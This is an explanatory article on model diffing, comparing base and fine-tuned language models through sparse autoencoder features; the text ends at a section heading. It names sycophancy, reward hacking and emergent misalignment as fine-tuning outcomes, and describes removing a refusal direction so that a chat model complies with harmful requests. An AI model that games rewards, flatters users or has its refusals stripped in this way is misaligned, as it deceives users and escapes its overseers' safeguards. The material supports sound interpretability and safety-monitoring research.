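# Recovering what fine-tuning changed from the learned features of a language model

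## What does it mean to recover a fine-tuned behaviour from features?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a language model on example responses. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into a chat assistant, teach a model a specialised task, or make it refuse dangerous requests. The changes are spread across millions or billions of numerical weights that nobody can interpret one by one. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, instead look for features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that stand for concepts a person could recognise, such as French text or an apology. If fine-tuning has changed a behaviour, some features should appear, disappear or switch on at different moments. A researcher with access to both the original model (the base model) and the fine-tuned model can look for these differences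 by comparing the two, which is called model diffing.

The motive for recovering a fine-tuned behaviour is mostly safety. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well on the training signal without doing the task) as behaviours that arise during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also introduce worse behaviours, sometimes by accident. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies models that became generally misaligned after being trained only on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Questioning a model reveals such a problem only if someone happens to send a prompt that triggers it. Examining the model's internals might reveal the problem without that prompt.

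### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An SFT dataset consists of pairs, each with a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁ to y_T. For one pair, training pushes down the loss

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) gives an equivalent reading: at every position the target is a distribution with all its probability on the token in the example. A token that the model already expected with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the pressure to change falls mostly on the surprising tokens. Prompt tokens usually add nothing. Training on them wastes gradient signal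 and can lead the model to memorise prompts, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, so that a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices and their shared inner dimension, the rank, caps how many independent directions the update can have. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that full fine-tuning makes changes of 10 to 100 times higher rank than typical LoRA settings allow. Even so, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes a regime in which LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning, and Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the result, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, gives LoRA's compute as roughly 67% of that used by full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas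 and colleagues, 2025) compared the resulting weight matrices and found that their singular value decompositions, which break a matrix into its main directions, have very different structure. Because two fine-tuned models can score the same while their weights differ in structure, a finding about features in a LoRA-trained model needs a separate check before anyone extends it to full-parameter training.

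Fine-tunes also differ in breadth. Chat-tuning is broad and changes tone, format, refusals and self-description across every subject. Narrow tuning adds one behaviour or belief, such as a kind of bad advice or a false fact. The distinction affects nearly every result in this area, because a narrow change may be much easier to find than a broad one, or may leave traces that broad tuning does not.

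### Activations and sparse autoencoders

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, so the vector after layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of the first 20 layers. The vector's value at one token and one layer is called an activation. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, an activation has 1,152 numbers. The activation difference is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's at the same token and layer, when both models process the same text.

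Single numbers in these vectors rarely mean anything on their own. One explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap, which works as long as only a few concepts are present at once. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to undo this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. It has two steps. The encoder turns the activation x into a long list of non-negative numbers, most of them zero:

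f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder then adds up one vector for each nonzero entry, scaled by that entry:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f, together with its column of W_dec, is a latent. The column is the latent's decoder vector, and the entry is its activation strength on this token. Dictionaries are much wider than the activations they describe; the public ones for Gemma 3 1B range from 16,384 to 262,144 latents. Training minimises

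‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, S penalises the use of many latents, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. The function σ and the penalty S vary, and four versions come up constantly:

- L1 penalises the sum of the latent activations, which drives small ones to zero but also shrinks the large ones.
- TopK keeps the K largest values for each token, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty.
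- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, K per token on average, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and zeroes anything below it.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced the batch version of TopK and reported better reconstruction at the same average sparsity. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found JumpReLU at least as accurate as TopK on Gemma 2 9B, and human raters judged the two methods' latents about equally interpretable. In model diffing, the L1 penalty can produce latents that look exclusive to one model when both models have the concept.

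Three numbers describe how well a dictionary works. L0 is the average count of active latents per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the mean squared reconstruction error by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the guess. The third replaces the activation with x̂ in the middle of the model's computation and measures how much worse next-token prediction becomes. Researchers often rescale that rise as cross-entropy loss recovered:

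(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

Here L_zero is the loss with the activation set to zero. The ratio makes the SAE look better than it is. For example, with invented but plausible losses of 12 for the zeroed model, 2.0 for the intact model and 2.1 for the model with the SAE spliced in, the ratio is 99%, even though a rise of 0.1 could mean that a good deal of behaviour has been lost.

None of these numbers measures whether a latent stands for a concept. The training loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, so meaning has to be tested separately. A common procedure has a language model read texts on which the latent is active, write a description, and then predict the latent's activation on other texts from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Each description is a hypothesis, and some are poor. When Cunningham and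 colleagues did this for the first five latents of one dictionary, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

### Three senses of recovery

Researchers use "recover" to mean at least three things: reconstructing the changed activations, naming the behaviour without being told what it is, and reproducing or removing the behaviour by manipulating features.

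In an invented example, a developer fine-tunes a chat model on cooking conversations in which the assistant always recommends baking cakes at 450°F, about a hundred degrees hotter than ordinary recipes call for. The base model outputs 350°F and the fine-tuned model outputs 450°F.

Reconstruction succeeds if the dictionary's latents rebuild the fine-tuned model's activations on baking questions, including the part that differs from the base model. That part can be small. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on several tasks and found that activations before and after had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, so they pointed in almost the same direction. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.96, the squared length of their difference is only 8% of the squared length of either vector. At 0.996, which Chopra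 measured in an early layer after training on a language-inference task, it is under 1%. These percentages do not convert exactly to FVU, which is relative to variance rather than squared length, but a dictionary could still have a low FVU on the fine-tuned activations while failing to reconstruct anything that fine-tuning changed. A fair test has to measure how well the dictionary recovers the difference itself, or the difference's effect on the output.

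For the output, the usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)]

The KL divergence between p and q is zero when they agree, and it grows when p gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under q. It falls when patching reconstructed features into a model moves its predictions closer to the fine-tuned model's. Cunningham and colleagues scored feature patches this way on a task about names in a sentence, and needed fewer of their features than principal components (the directions of greatest variance) to get equally close. An average over many tokens can mislead here too, because the cake model may differ from its base on one token in two hundred, the one that gives the temperature.

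Naming succeeds if an investigator who knows nothing about the training data writes down that the model recommends baking cakes at 450°F. "Something about baking" is a much weaker result, and whether it counts depends on the grader. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) studies real models with false baking facts trained into them. It uses a five-point scale on which vocabulary from the right domain alone earns at most a 2. A 4 requires two to four specific names, numbers or mechanisms, and a 5 requires at least five.

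Control succeeds if acting on the features switches the behaviour on or off. Steering adds a direction v to the activations while the model generates text, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Adding the right latent's decoder vector should make the base model recommend 450°F. Ablation removes a latent's contribution, and should make the fine-tuned model recommend 350°F again while still giving correct temperatures for bread. Replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction also removes the reconstruction error, which may have carried part of the behaviour. To avoid this, the researcher can apply only the decoded change to the original activation, which leaves the error in place (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*).

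A method can easily achieve one of these without the others. A dictionary might reconstruct the cake model's activations from forty latents with labels like "numbers in recipes", "ovens" and "confident instructions", and nobody reading the list would guess that the model had learned to recommend 450°F. Or a single latent might fire on oven temperatures, with 450°F in all its strongest examples, which is enough to name the behaviour even if the dictionary fails to capture most of the activation difference. Control is also possible without understanding. Adding the raw activation difference to the base model may make it start recommending 450°F, even though the vector is still an unlabelled list of numbers. And a correctly labelled latent may be useless for control. For example, a latent might reliably detect the string "450°F" in what the model has just read, but ablating it would leave the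 advice unchanged if the model produces the temperature by another mechanism.

Ablating latents that can reproduce a behaviour also may not remove it. If two sets of latents can each produce the false temperature, steering with either set reproduces it, but ablating only one leaves the other to produce it. Ablating a general "oven temperature" latent may stop the model from saying 450°F, but only by stopping it from giving any temperature, which removes the behaviour without recovering what fine-tuning added.

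Lamsiyah and colleagues make similar distinctions in their survey of 138 studies, and also distinguish controlling a behaviour from finding the mechanism behind it. They describe edits that change a model's answer by activating a dormant pathway. Such an edit controls the behaviour but provides little evidence about how the model produces it without the edit.

To score a method, researchers need cases where they know what fine-tuning changed. They use model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. Minder and colleagues use 33 of them, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The set includes a real counterpart of the cake example, but its makers trained it on whole synthetic documents about baking, whereas the invented developer used assistant responses. They also warn that narrow organisms may be poor stand-ins for broad fine-tuning such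 as chat-tuning, so they may be an easy test for a method.

The answer key can also be incomplete. Brzozowski and colleagues repeatedly extracted a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, from models trained on five unrelated sets of false facts. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented and reused her. In four of the five sets, she appears in between a quarter and just over half of the documents. A method that reported her would have recovered something the fine-tuning added, but a grader with only the list of intended facts would have given it no credit.

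### Where the features come from

Researchers can learn the dictionary from the base model, from the fine-tuned model, or from the pair. A base dictionary is often already available, because laboratories publish them for popular open models, and it gives a fixed vocabulary for describing both versions. It can show that the cake model now activates "oven" or "high numbers" in unexpected contexts, but it has no latent for a direction that fine-tuning created. A dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model can include such a latent, but researchers must then find the new latents among tens of thousands of others. Methods that use the pair build the comparison into training. They train either a crosscoder, which is a single dictionary for both models, or an SAE on the differences between the models' activations.

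## Do features learned on the base model still describe the fine-tuned model?

Starting with a dictionary trained on the base model takes the least work. Public databases describe the latents in published dictionaries, so someone who has just fine-tuned a popular open model can begin comparing the same day. But the comparison works only if the base model's latents still fit the fine-tuned model's activations.

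### The transfer test

To check the fit, a researcher runs the fine-tuned model on some text, records its activations at one layer, and passes them through the frozen base dictionary. The researcher then measures the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the number of active latents, and how much the reconstructions worsen next-token prediction. These results need to be compared with the dictionary's results on the base model's own activations, which show its normal performance, and with those of a second dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model, which show how well a purpose-built dictionary could do.

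Researchers ran this test on chat models in 2024. On Mistral 7B, splicing the base dictionary into the middle of the chat model harmed next-token prediction about as little as splicing in a dictionary trained on the chat model, although the base dictionary needed more active latents. A small Qwen model gave similar results. The failures occurred on fewer than 1% of activations, mostly at special tokens such as the marker that opens every text, where the activation vectors are unusually long. These errors disrupted later layers so much that the researchers excluded them from many of their measurements. Training the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens repaired them, whereas training a chat dictionary from scratch had taken 800 million.

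Gemma 2B, from the first generation of Google's open models, was an exception. Its base dictionary failed on the chat version, whose weights had moved unusually far during tuning. Tests on specialised fine-tunes later in 2024 also gave mixed results. A mathematics version of Mistral 7B had activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the base model's, and the base dictionary explained 58% of their variance, compared with 68% on the base model. For a Python-coding version of Gemma 2B, the average similarity was 0.67 and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was above 11, far worse than always guessing the average activation. The Python model descended from Gemma's chat version, so two rounds of tuning separated it from the model the dictionary was trained on. Although the dictionary failed as a whole, about a tenth of the ordinary latents that the researchers sampled kept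 an activation pattern that correlated above 0.8 with the original one.

According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every dictionary trained on a pretrained Gemma 3 model comes with a version fine-tuned for the chat model.

### Separating new text from a new model

Chat models mostly process conversations, while base dictionaries are usually trained on general pretraining text. If a base dictionary does badly on a chat model, the cause could be fine-tuning's changes to the model or the difference in text.

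Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured the two effects separately. They used the base and chat versions of six models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion, and Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion. They trained a TopK dictionary at each of three points in every base model, about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through its layers. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents, 100 of them active per token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of a pretraining corpus. They then froze each dictionary and measured its FVU for the base model on pretraining text, the base model on conversations between users and chatbots, and the chat model on those same conversations.

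Switching the text to conversations raised FVU by about 5% on the base model. Using the chat model instead added another 2 to 3%, so roughly two-thirds of the total increase came from the change of text. Comparing only the base model on the original text with the chat model on conversations would have made the whole increase look like an effect of fine-tuning.

A dictionary trained on the chat model did about 9% better than the transferred one. That figure combines two advantages, because the dictionary had learned from conversations as well as from the chat model. The chat dictionary also had only 0.5 billion training tokens, a quarter as many as the transferred one, which may have reduced its lead. Training a dictionary on the base model as it processes conversations would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model. If that dictionary closed most of the gap, researchers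 could keep using base dictionaries and train them on conversations.

The two Qwen models showed almost no loss in any situation. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's base models having already seen a lot of conversation during pretraining. That would fit the rest of their results, although they did not test it. The Qwen dictionaries were trained on the same pretraining corpus as the others, so if the explanation is right, the benefit came from how the Qwen base models represent conversations, not from the dictionaries' training data.

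Whether a base model's dictionary still works after fine-tuning may also depend on the layer. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Dream 7B, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained one dictionary on the base version and one on the instruction-tuned version, with identical settings, and inserted each into the instruction-tuned model. At five of the six layers tested, the two dictionaries had almost the same effect on the model's predictions. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base dictionary damaged predictions much more than the instruction-tuned one did, especially while the model was answering instructions. Galichin and colleagues stopped at about 75% depth, so they would have missed a failure confined to the last layers.

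### How a good reconstruction can miss the whole change

Because fine-tuning changes so little of the activation, an extra 2 to 3% of unexplained variance could include much of what the researcher is looking for.

Suppose a layer has three dimensions, and on some token the base model's activation is (10, 0, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (10, 0, 1). The base dictionary has latents for the first two directions but none for the third, which the base model never used, so it rebuilds the fine-tuned activation as (10, 0, 0). The squared error is 1 and the activation's squared length is 101, so the dictionary has rebuilt 99% of the squared length but none of the change, (0, 0, 1). Every latent has the same value before and after fine-tuning, so the latents would not reveal the change even if the third number is what makes the cake model recommend 450°F.

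To score the difference itself, let d be the activation difference and d̂ the difference between the two reconstructions. Then

d − d̂ = (x_ft − x̂_ft) − (x_base − x̂_base)

where x_ft and x_base are the two activations. The part of the change that the dictionary misses is the change in its reconstruction error. A dictionary with large errors can capture a fine-tune perfectly if it makes the same errors on both models, and one with tiny errors can miss the fine-tune altogether.

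Real dictionaries are overcomplete, meaning they have more latents than the activation has dimensions, so some combination of their decoder vectors can usually reach any direction. Suppose the small dictionary in the example also had a latent for French wine, with decoder vector (0, 0.8, 0.6), and one for tax law, with (0, −0.8, 0.6). Adding 0.83 of each produces approximately (0, 0, 1). The dictionary can now rebuild the change, but a researcher who lists the latents that switched on will find French wine and tax law, which are unrelated to baking.

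Galichin and colleagues have some evidence about the change itself. They selected tokens of pretraining text on which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which came to between 13% and 17% of tokens depending on depth. On these they computed

‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

which compares the reconstruction error with the size of the change. In the three-dimensional example the ratio is exactly 1 for the dictionary that lacks the third direction. In the real models it was between 0.3 and 0.7. To get below 1, a reconstruction has to lie closer to the chat activation than the base activation does, so the base latents must have captured part of what chat-tuning did. Galichin and colleagues take this as support for their view that tuning mostly changes when existing latents activate, which they also test on refusals.

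That result may not hold for every token, because it was measured only on the tokens with the largest changes. On the other 83 to 87%, the change is smaller, and the same dictionary's errors could easily be larger than the change. Even on the selected tokens, the remaining error was 30 to 70% of the squared size of the change, and this ratio does not show whether the captured part included the behaviour of interest.

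Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, passed the activation difference through a base dictionary. The fine-tuned models were four LoRA versions of Gemma 2 9B, with ranks from 4 to 32, each trained on 10,000 instruction-following examples. The dictionaries were Google's public ones, with 16,384 latents. At all six layers and all four ranks, the reconstruction error was 1.13 to 2.46 times as long as the difference. A dictionary that returned only zeros would have a ratio of 1. New dictionaries trained on the differences had ratios between 0.34 and 0.65 on unseen text.

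This test is harsher than it needs to be, so its result may overstate the base dictionary's failure. The encoder's thresholds and bias terms suit whole activations, and a bare difference is an unfamiliar kind of input. Because the encoder is not linear, reconstructing d gives a different answer from reconstructing both activations and subtracting. The decoder also adds its own bias vector to every output. The errors were worst at layer 5, where the differences were shortest, which is consistent with the dictionary adding something of roughly fixed size each time. The fairer measurement is d̂, for which both activations are encoded whole.

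Prasanth K also checked whether the latents learned from the differences resembled any base latents. The new decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.07 with their closest matches among the 16,384 base vectors, and Prasanth K takes this weak alignment as a sign that LoRA uses partly distinct directions. But in 3,584 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 random vectors would also have a cosine of roughly 0.07. The result could come from new directions or from latents that had barely moved from their random starting values, which is a real possibility when the training data come from only 2,000 prompts.

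### Similar activations, different latents

Chopra compared the latents themselves and found much larger changes than the raw activations had shown. Chopra started from Gemma 3 1B IT, which is already a chat model, and used the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries made for it. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the model, one each on language inference (MultiNLI), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and calling software tools. The first three had 2,000 training examples each and the last had 50. On held-out examples, Chopra encoded the activations from before and after fine-tuning with the same frozen dictionary, then computed the cosine similarity between the two lists of latent activations.

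These are the similarities at the end of training for an early and a late layer of the model's 26, using the dictionary with 262,144 latents:

| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, latents | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
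| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The latents also kept changing after the activations had nearly stopped changing. For language inference at layer 22, the similarity of the activations fell from 0.971 after 400 examples to 0.960 after 2,000, while the similarity of the latents fell from 0.740 to 0.557.

The thresholds in these JumpReLU dictionaries account for some of the gap. Suppose two latents both have a threshold of 2, and fine-tuning moves their values from (2.1, 3) to (1.9, 3). Before thresholding, the two pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.999. Thresholding sets the 1.9 to 0 because it is below 2, and the similarity drops to 0.82.

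The number of latents also matters because a wide dictionary may contain near-duplicates, such as one latent for oven temperatures in recipes and another for oven temperatures in appliance manuals. If 100 equally strong latents are active and fine-tuning swaps 44 of them for close neighbours, the cosine similarity between the lists of latents before and after fine-tuning drops to 0.56. The activation, which is the sum of the latents' contributions, hardly changes because the replacements have nearly the same decoder vectors. The similarity between the lists still drops because the measure treats every latent as unrelated to every other.

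The encoder also contributes in a less obvious way, by first subtracting a bias vector from each activation. If this vector is close to the average activation, the subtraction removes a large component that the two models share and that kept the raw similarity near 1. In the three-dimensional example, subtracting (10, 0, 0) leaves (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which share no nonzero component.

A latent similarity of 0.557 doesn't contradict the good reconstructions that Galichin and colleagues found. It is also hard to interpret on its own, because any small change to the activations would push some latents across their thresholds. Chopra does not report the useful control, which would be a random change of the same magnitude.

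#### Which latents changed

Chopra next tried to identify the affected latents. He took the activation differences across many tokens, subtracted their average, and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which they vary. He then added each direction separately to 500 base-model activations, scaled to one standard deviation of the differences along that direction, and counted the latents that flipped between active and inactive. For directions that caused unusually many flips, he looked up descriptions of the ten most frequently flipped latents and had a language model sort them into seven categories. One category, "collateral", was for very specific or apparently unrelated concepts.

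Many of the flipped latents had no clear connection to the training task. Latents about computer code were the largest group at layer 22 after both mathematics training (25%) and language-inference training (40%), though neither dataset involves programming. At layer 7, half of the latents flipped by mathematics training had no clear connection to mathematics. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning also disturbs features unrelated to the task.

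The percentages rest on very few latents. The 25% is 5 out of 20, the 40% is 4 out of 10, and the half is 5 out of 10. The unrelated latents also have another possible explanation, the French wine problem. Fine-tuning may have added a direction that the dictionary has no latent for, and the dictionary may have spread it over latents that overlap with it. Chopra's comparison of dictionary widths gives this explanation some support. At layer 22, widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 262,144 latents reduced the collateral share from 42.5% to 12% for tool calling and from 40% to 10% for refusal training. If fine-tuning were disturbing those unrelated concepts, a wider dictionary should not make most of them disappear. For language inference, however, the share was 30% at both widths, and at layer 7 there was no consistent trend.

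Chopra also reports that refusal training, unlike the other tasks, affects early layers more than late ones, based on the 30 latents it flipped at layer 7 and the 10 at layer 22. But each unusual direction contributes ten latents by design, so only three directions passed the statistical cutoff at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarity scores suggest the opposite pattern. Refusal training changed the latents at layer 7 much less than those at layer 22, and slightly less than mathematics or language inference training changed them.

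The procedure also misses anything that fine-tuning added equally to every token, because it subtracts the average difference. A constant shift towards some subject or tone, for example, would never appear among the directions that Chopra tested.

### Information left in the reconstruction error

If a base dictionary misses part of a fine-tune, the missing part is in the reconstruction error, which most feature-based analyses discard. This matters because the error has a good deal of structure. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. Larger dictionaries mostly reconstructed activations poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones, so adding latents may not be enough to recover what is missing.

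*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) provides direct evidence that traces of fine-tuning end up in the residual, the part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The experiments concern membership inference, which means working out whether a particular document was in a model's training data. The researchers trained separate detectors on the dictionary's reconstruction and on the residual. In controlled experiments with Pythia, a family of open research models, detection was weaker from the reconstruction than from the full activation, and detectors given the residual recovered much of the lost signal. Detection also worked better from the residual than from the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and dictionary tested, across six model architectures. Differences in document length, vocabulary or activation size did not explain the pattern.

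Ablating latents to remove a fine-tuned behaviour changes only what the dictionary represents, so evidence of the training data can survive in the reconstruction error. This evidence doesn't show that the model still has the behaviour, because a detector can pick up a signal that the model never uses. Later experiments with crosscoders address whether the reconstruction error also has a causal effect on the model's outputs.

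### Predicting misalignment from base latents

A dictionary trained on the base model could miss much of what fine-tuning changed and still be useful if its latents gave warning of dangerous changes. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of whether they do. Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that narrow training on bad advice can cause. Nghiem and colleagues wanted to detect it from activations during training, without questioning the model at every stage.

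Their own method uses seven directions, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. To find each direction, they gave the original model system prompts that encouraged the trait and others that discouraged it, and took the difference between the average activations. They then fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. At each checkpoint, they measured how far the average activation on 115 neutral prompts had moved along the seven directions. Using four datasets, they fitted a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these movements, then tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. They counted 217 of these checkpoints as dangerous because more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned.

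The seven traits missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced them with the latents of an SAE trained only on the original model's activations, the miss rate rose to between 31.8% and 41.9%, depending on the statistical model. The latents did worse than the length of the average activation change, a single number with no information about direction, which missed 24.0%. The best SAE version also raised false alarms on 19.9% of the safe checkpoints, compared with 2.0% for both the traits and the length.

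However, this SAE represents base dictionaries poorly. It had only 256 latents for activations with 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, so it could not have reconstructed most directions even in principle. The dictionaries that Galichin and colleagues transferred had 256 times as many latents. Nghiem and colleagues also trained each SAE in a few seconds on a small sample. At each checkpoint, they encoded a single activation averaged over all 115 prompts, which would weaken the signal from any latent that responds to only a few of them. A full-sized dictionary applied token by token might do considerably better.

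The traits were chosen for the task, and that choice helped a lot. Seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. All the trait directions came from the model before the harmful fine-tuning, so directions learned beforehand can track at least this kind of change very well when researchers know which ones to look at.

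## Does fine-tuning create new concepts or reuse old ones?

A base dictionary can fit a chat model fairly well without showing how fine-tuning produced the new behaviour. Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning recombines concepts the base model already had, while other researchers have found signs of directions that base dictionaries lack. A safety team can monitor a fixed list of known latents if fine-tuning only reuses concepts, but if it creates new ones, that list will have gaps where the behaviour is new.

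### Four ways to change a behaviour

At least four different changes inside the cake model could make it recommend 450°F, and each predicts something different in a base dictionary.

| What fine-tuning did | Example in the cake model | What the base dictionary shows |
|---|---|---|
| Made an old latent fire more strongly | "High temperature" already fired on baking questions and now fires twice as strongly | The same latents are active, one with a larger value |
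| Made an old latent fire in new contexts | "Pizza oven", which used to fire only on pizza, now fires on cakes | A familiar latent is active on text where it used to be inactive |
| Combined old latents in a new way | Forty latents for numbers, ovens and instructions each shift a little, and only their sum means 450°F | Many small shifts, none of which explains the behaviour alone |
| Added a direction the dictionary lacks | A new direction means "bake it a hundred degrees hotter" | Reconstruction error grows, or unrelated latents switch on |

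Galichin and colleagues use the term feature drift for changes in when or how strongly existing latents activate. The categories have no sharp boundaries, and a missing direction can easily be mistaken for a new combination, as in the earlier three-dimensional example, where French wine and tax law represented the new direction.

### How much the active latents overlap

Galichin and colleagues support feature drift with two measurements on tokens where the base and chat activations differ most. One is the ratio of reconstruction error to the size of the change, already described, which came to between 0.3 and 0.7. They call it the explained ratio. The other, the intersection ratio, compares the sets of latents active in the two models on the same token:

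|F_base ∩ F_chat| / |F_base ∪ F_chat|

The ratio is 1 if the same latents are active in both models and 0 if none are shared. The measured values ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Since these dictionaries allow 100 active latents per token, a ratio of 0.1 means the two models share about 18 of their 100, and 0.5 means they share about 67.

Galichin and colleagues conclude from the low intersection ratio that tuning moved the chat model onto different existing latents. They reject the explanation that the dictionary fits the chat model badly, because the reconstructions are good. But good reconstruction and low overlap can also occur when the concept is new. In the French wine example, the dictionary reconstructs the fine-tuned activation perfectly, so the explained ratio is 0. One latent is active in both models and two are active only after fine-tuning, so the intersection ratio is a third. Both numbers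 are consistent with feature drift, although fine-tuning added a direction unrelated to wine or tax. Near-duplicate latents could also lower the overlap without any change of concept. The two ratios show that base latents can express much of the change, but not whether their labels still describe them correctly.

### Refusal in Gemma 2 2B

A case study of refusal addresses the question more directly, because chat models refuse harmful requests and base models mostly do not. Earlier work had found that a single direction largely controls refusal in chat models. Galichin and colleagues computed this direction at layer 15 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They took the average activation at the last token before the response for harmful instructions and subtracted the average for harmless ones.

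They then tried to rebuild the direction from latents in the base dictionary. For every latent, they computed how much more it activated on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, and kept the k latents with the largest differences. They did this once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's. For each selection, they found the non-negative weights that brought the weighted sum of the latents' decoder vectors closest to the refusal direction.

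| Latents used (k) | Cosine, chosen from base activity | Cosine, chosen from chat activity | Error left, base | Error left, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.987 | 0.912 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.927 | 0.861 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.902 | 0.811 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.882 | 0.738 |

The error is a fraction of the direction's squared length. Only 5 of the 64 latents appeared in both selections. Galichin and colleagues take this as evidence that chat-tuning led the model to use a different set of existing latents to detect harmful requests.

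Removing the chat-chosen combination from the activations made the chat model comply with most harmful requests, about as often as removing the refusal direction itself did. Adding the combination made the model refuse many harmless requests. The base-chosen combination had much smaller effects in both tests.

This is good evidence that directions from a base dictionary can control a behaviour that chat-tuning introduced. It's weaker evidence that tuning built refusal entirely from old concepts, because a cosine of 0.51 leaves 74% of the squared length unexplained. Some of the remainder could be a new direction, or it could come from the text used to train the dictionary. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report from 2024, describes this effect of training text in a small Qwen chat model. An SAE trained on web text could not rebuild the refusal direction from a few interpretable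 latents, even though it was trained on the chat model's own activations. An SAE trained on chat data did better.

The comparison between the two selections also favors the latents chosen from the chat model. The dictionary's estimate of the refusal direction is a sum of decoder vectors, each weighted by how much more its latent fires on harmful prompts than on harmless ones in the chat model. Choosing the latents with the largest differences therefore picks out the largest terms of that sum, so these latents were almost bound to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction better. A fairer test would also check which selection better rebuilds the base model's difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

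The prompts also differed. The chat model received each instruction inside its chat template, and the base model received it followed by a line break, so some latents may have responded to the template instead of the tuning. The small overlap between the lists does not show that the latents on the chat model's list were inactive in the base model, since a latent that ranked 65th in the base model would not have made its list.

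Galichin and colleagues report no control with random latents. Some of the fit would certainly happen by chance, though probably not much. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so a combination of 64 random directions would reach a cosine of about 0.17, even with unrestricted weights. But dictionary latents are not random directions, so a better control would draw 64 latents at random from those active on the same tokens and repeat the steering and ablation with them. The study also covers only one behaviour, refusal, in one small model.

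### Persona features in GPT-4o

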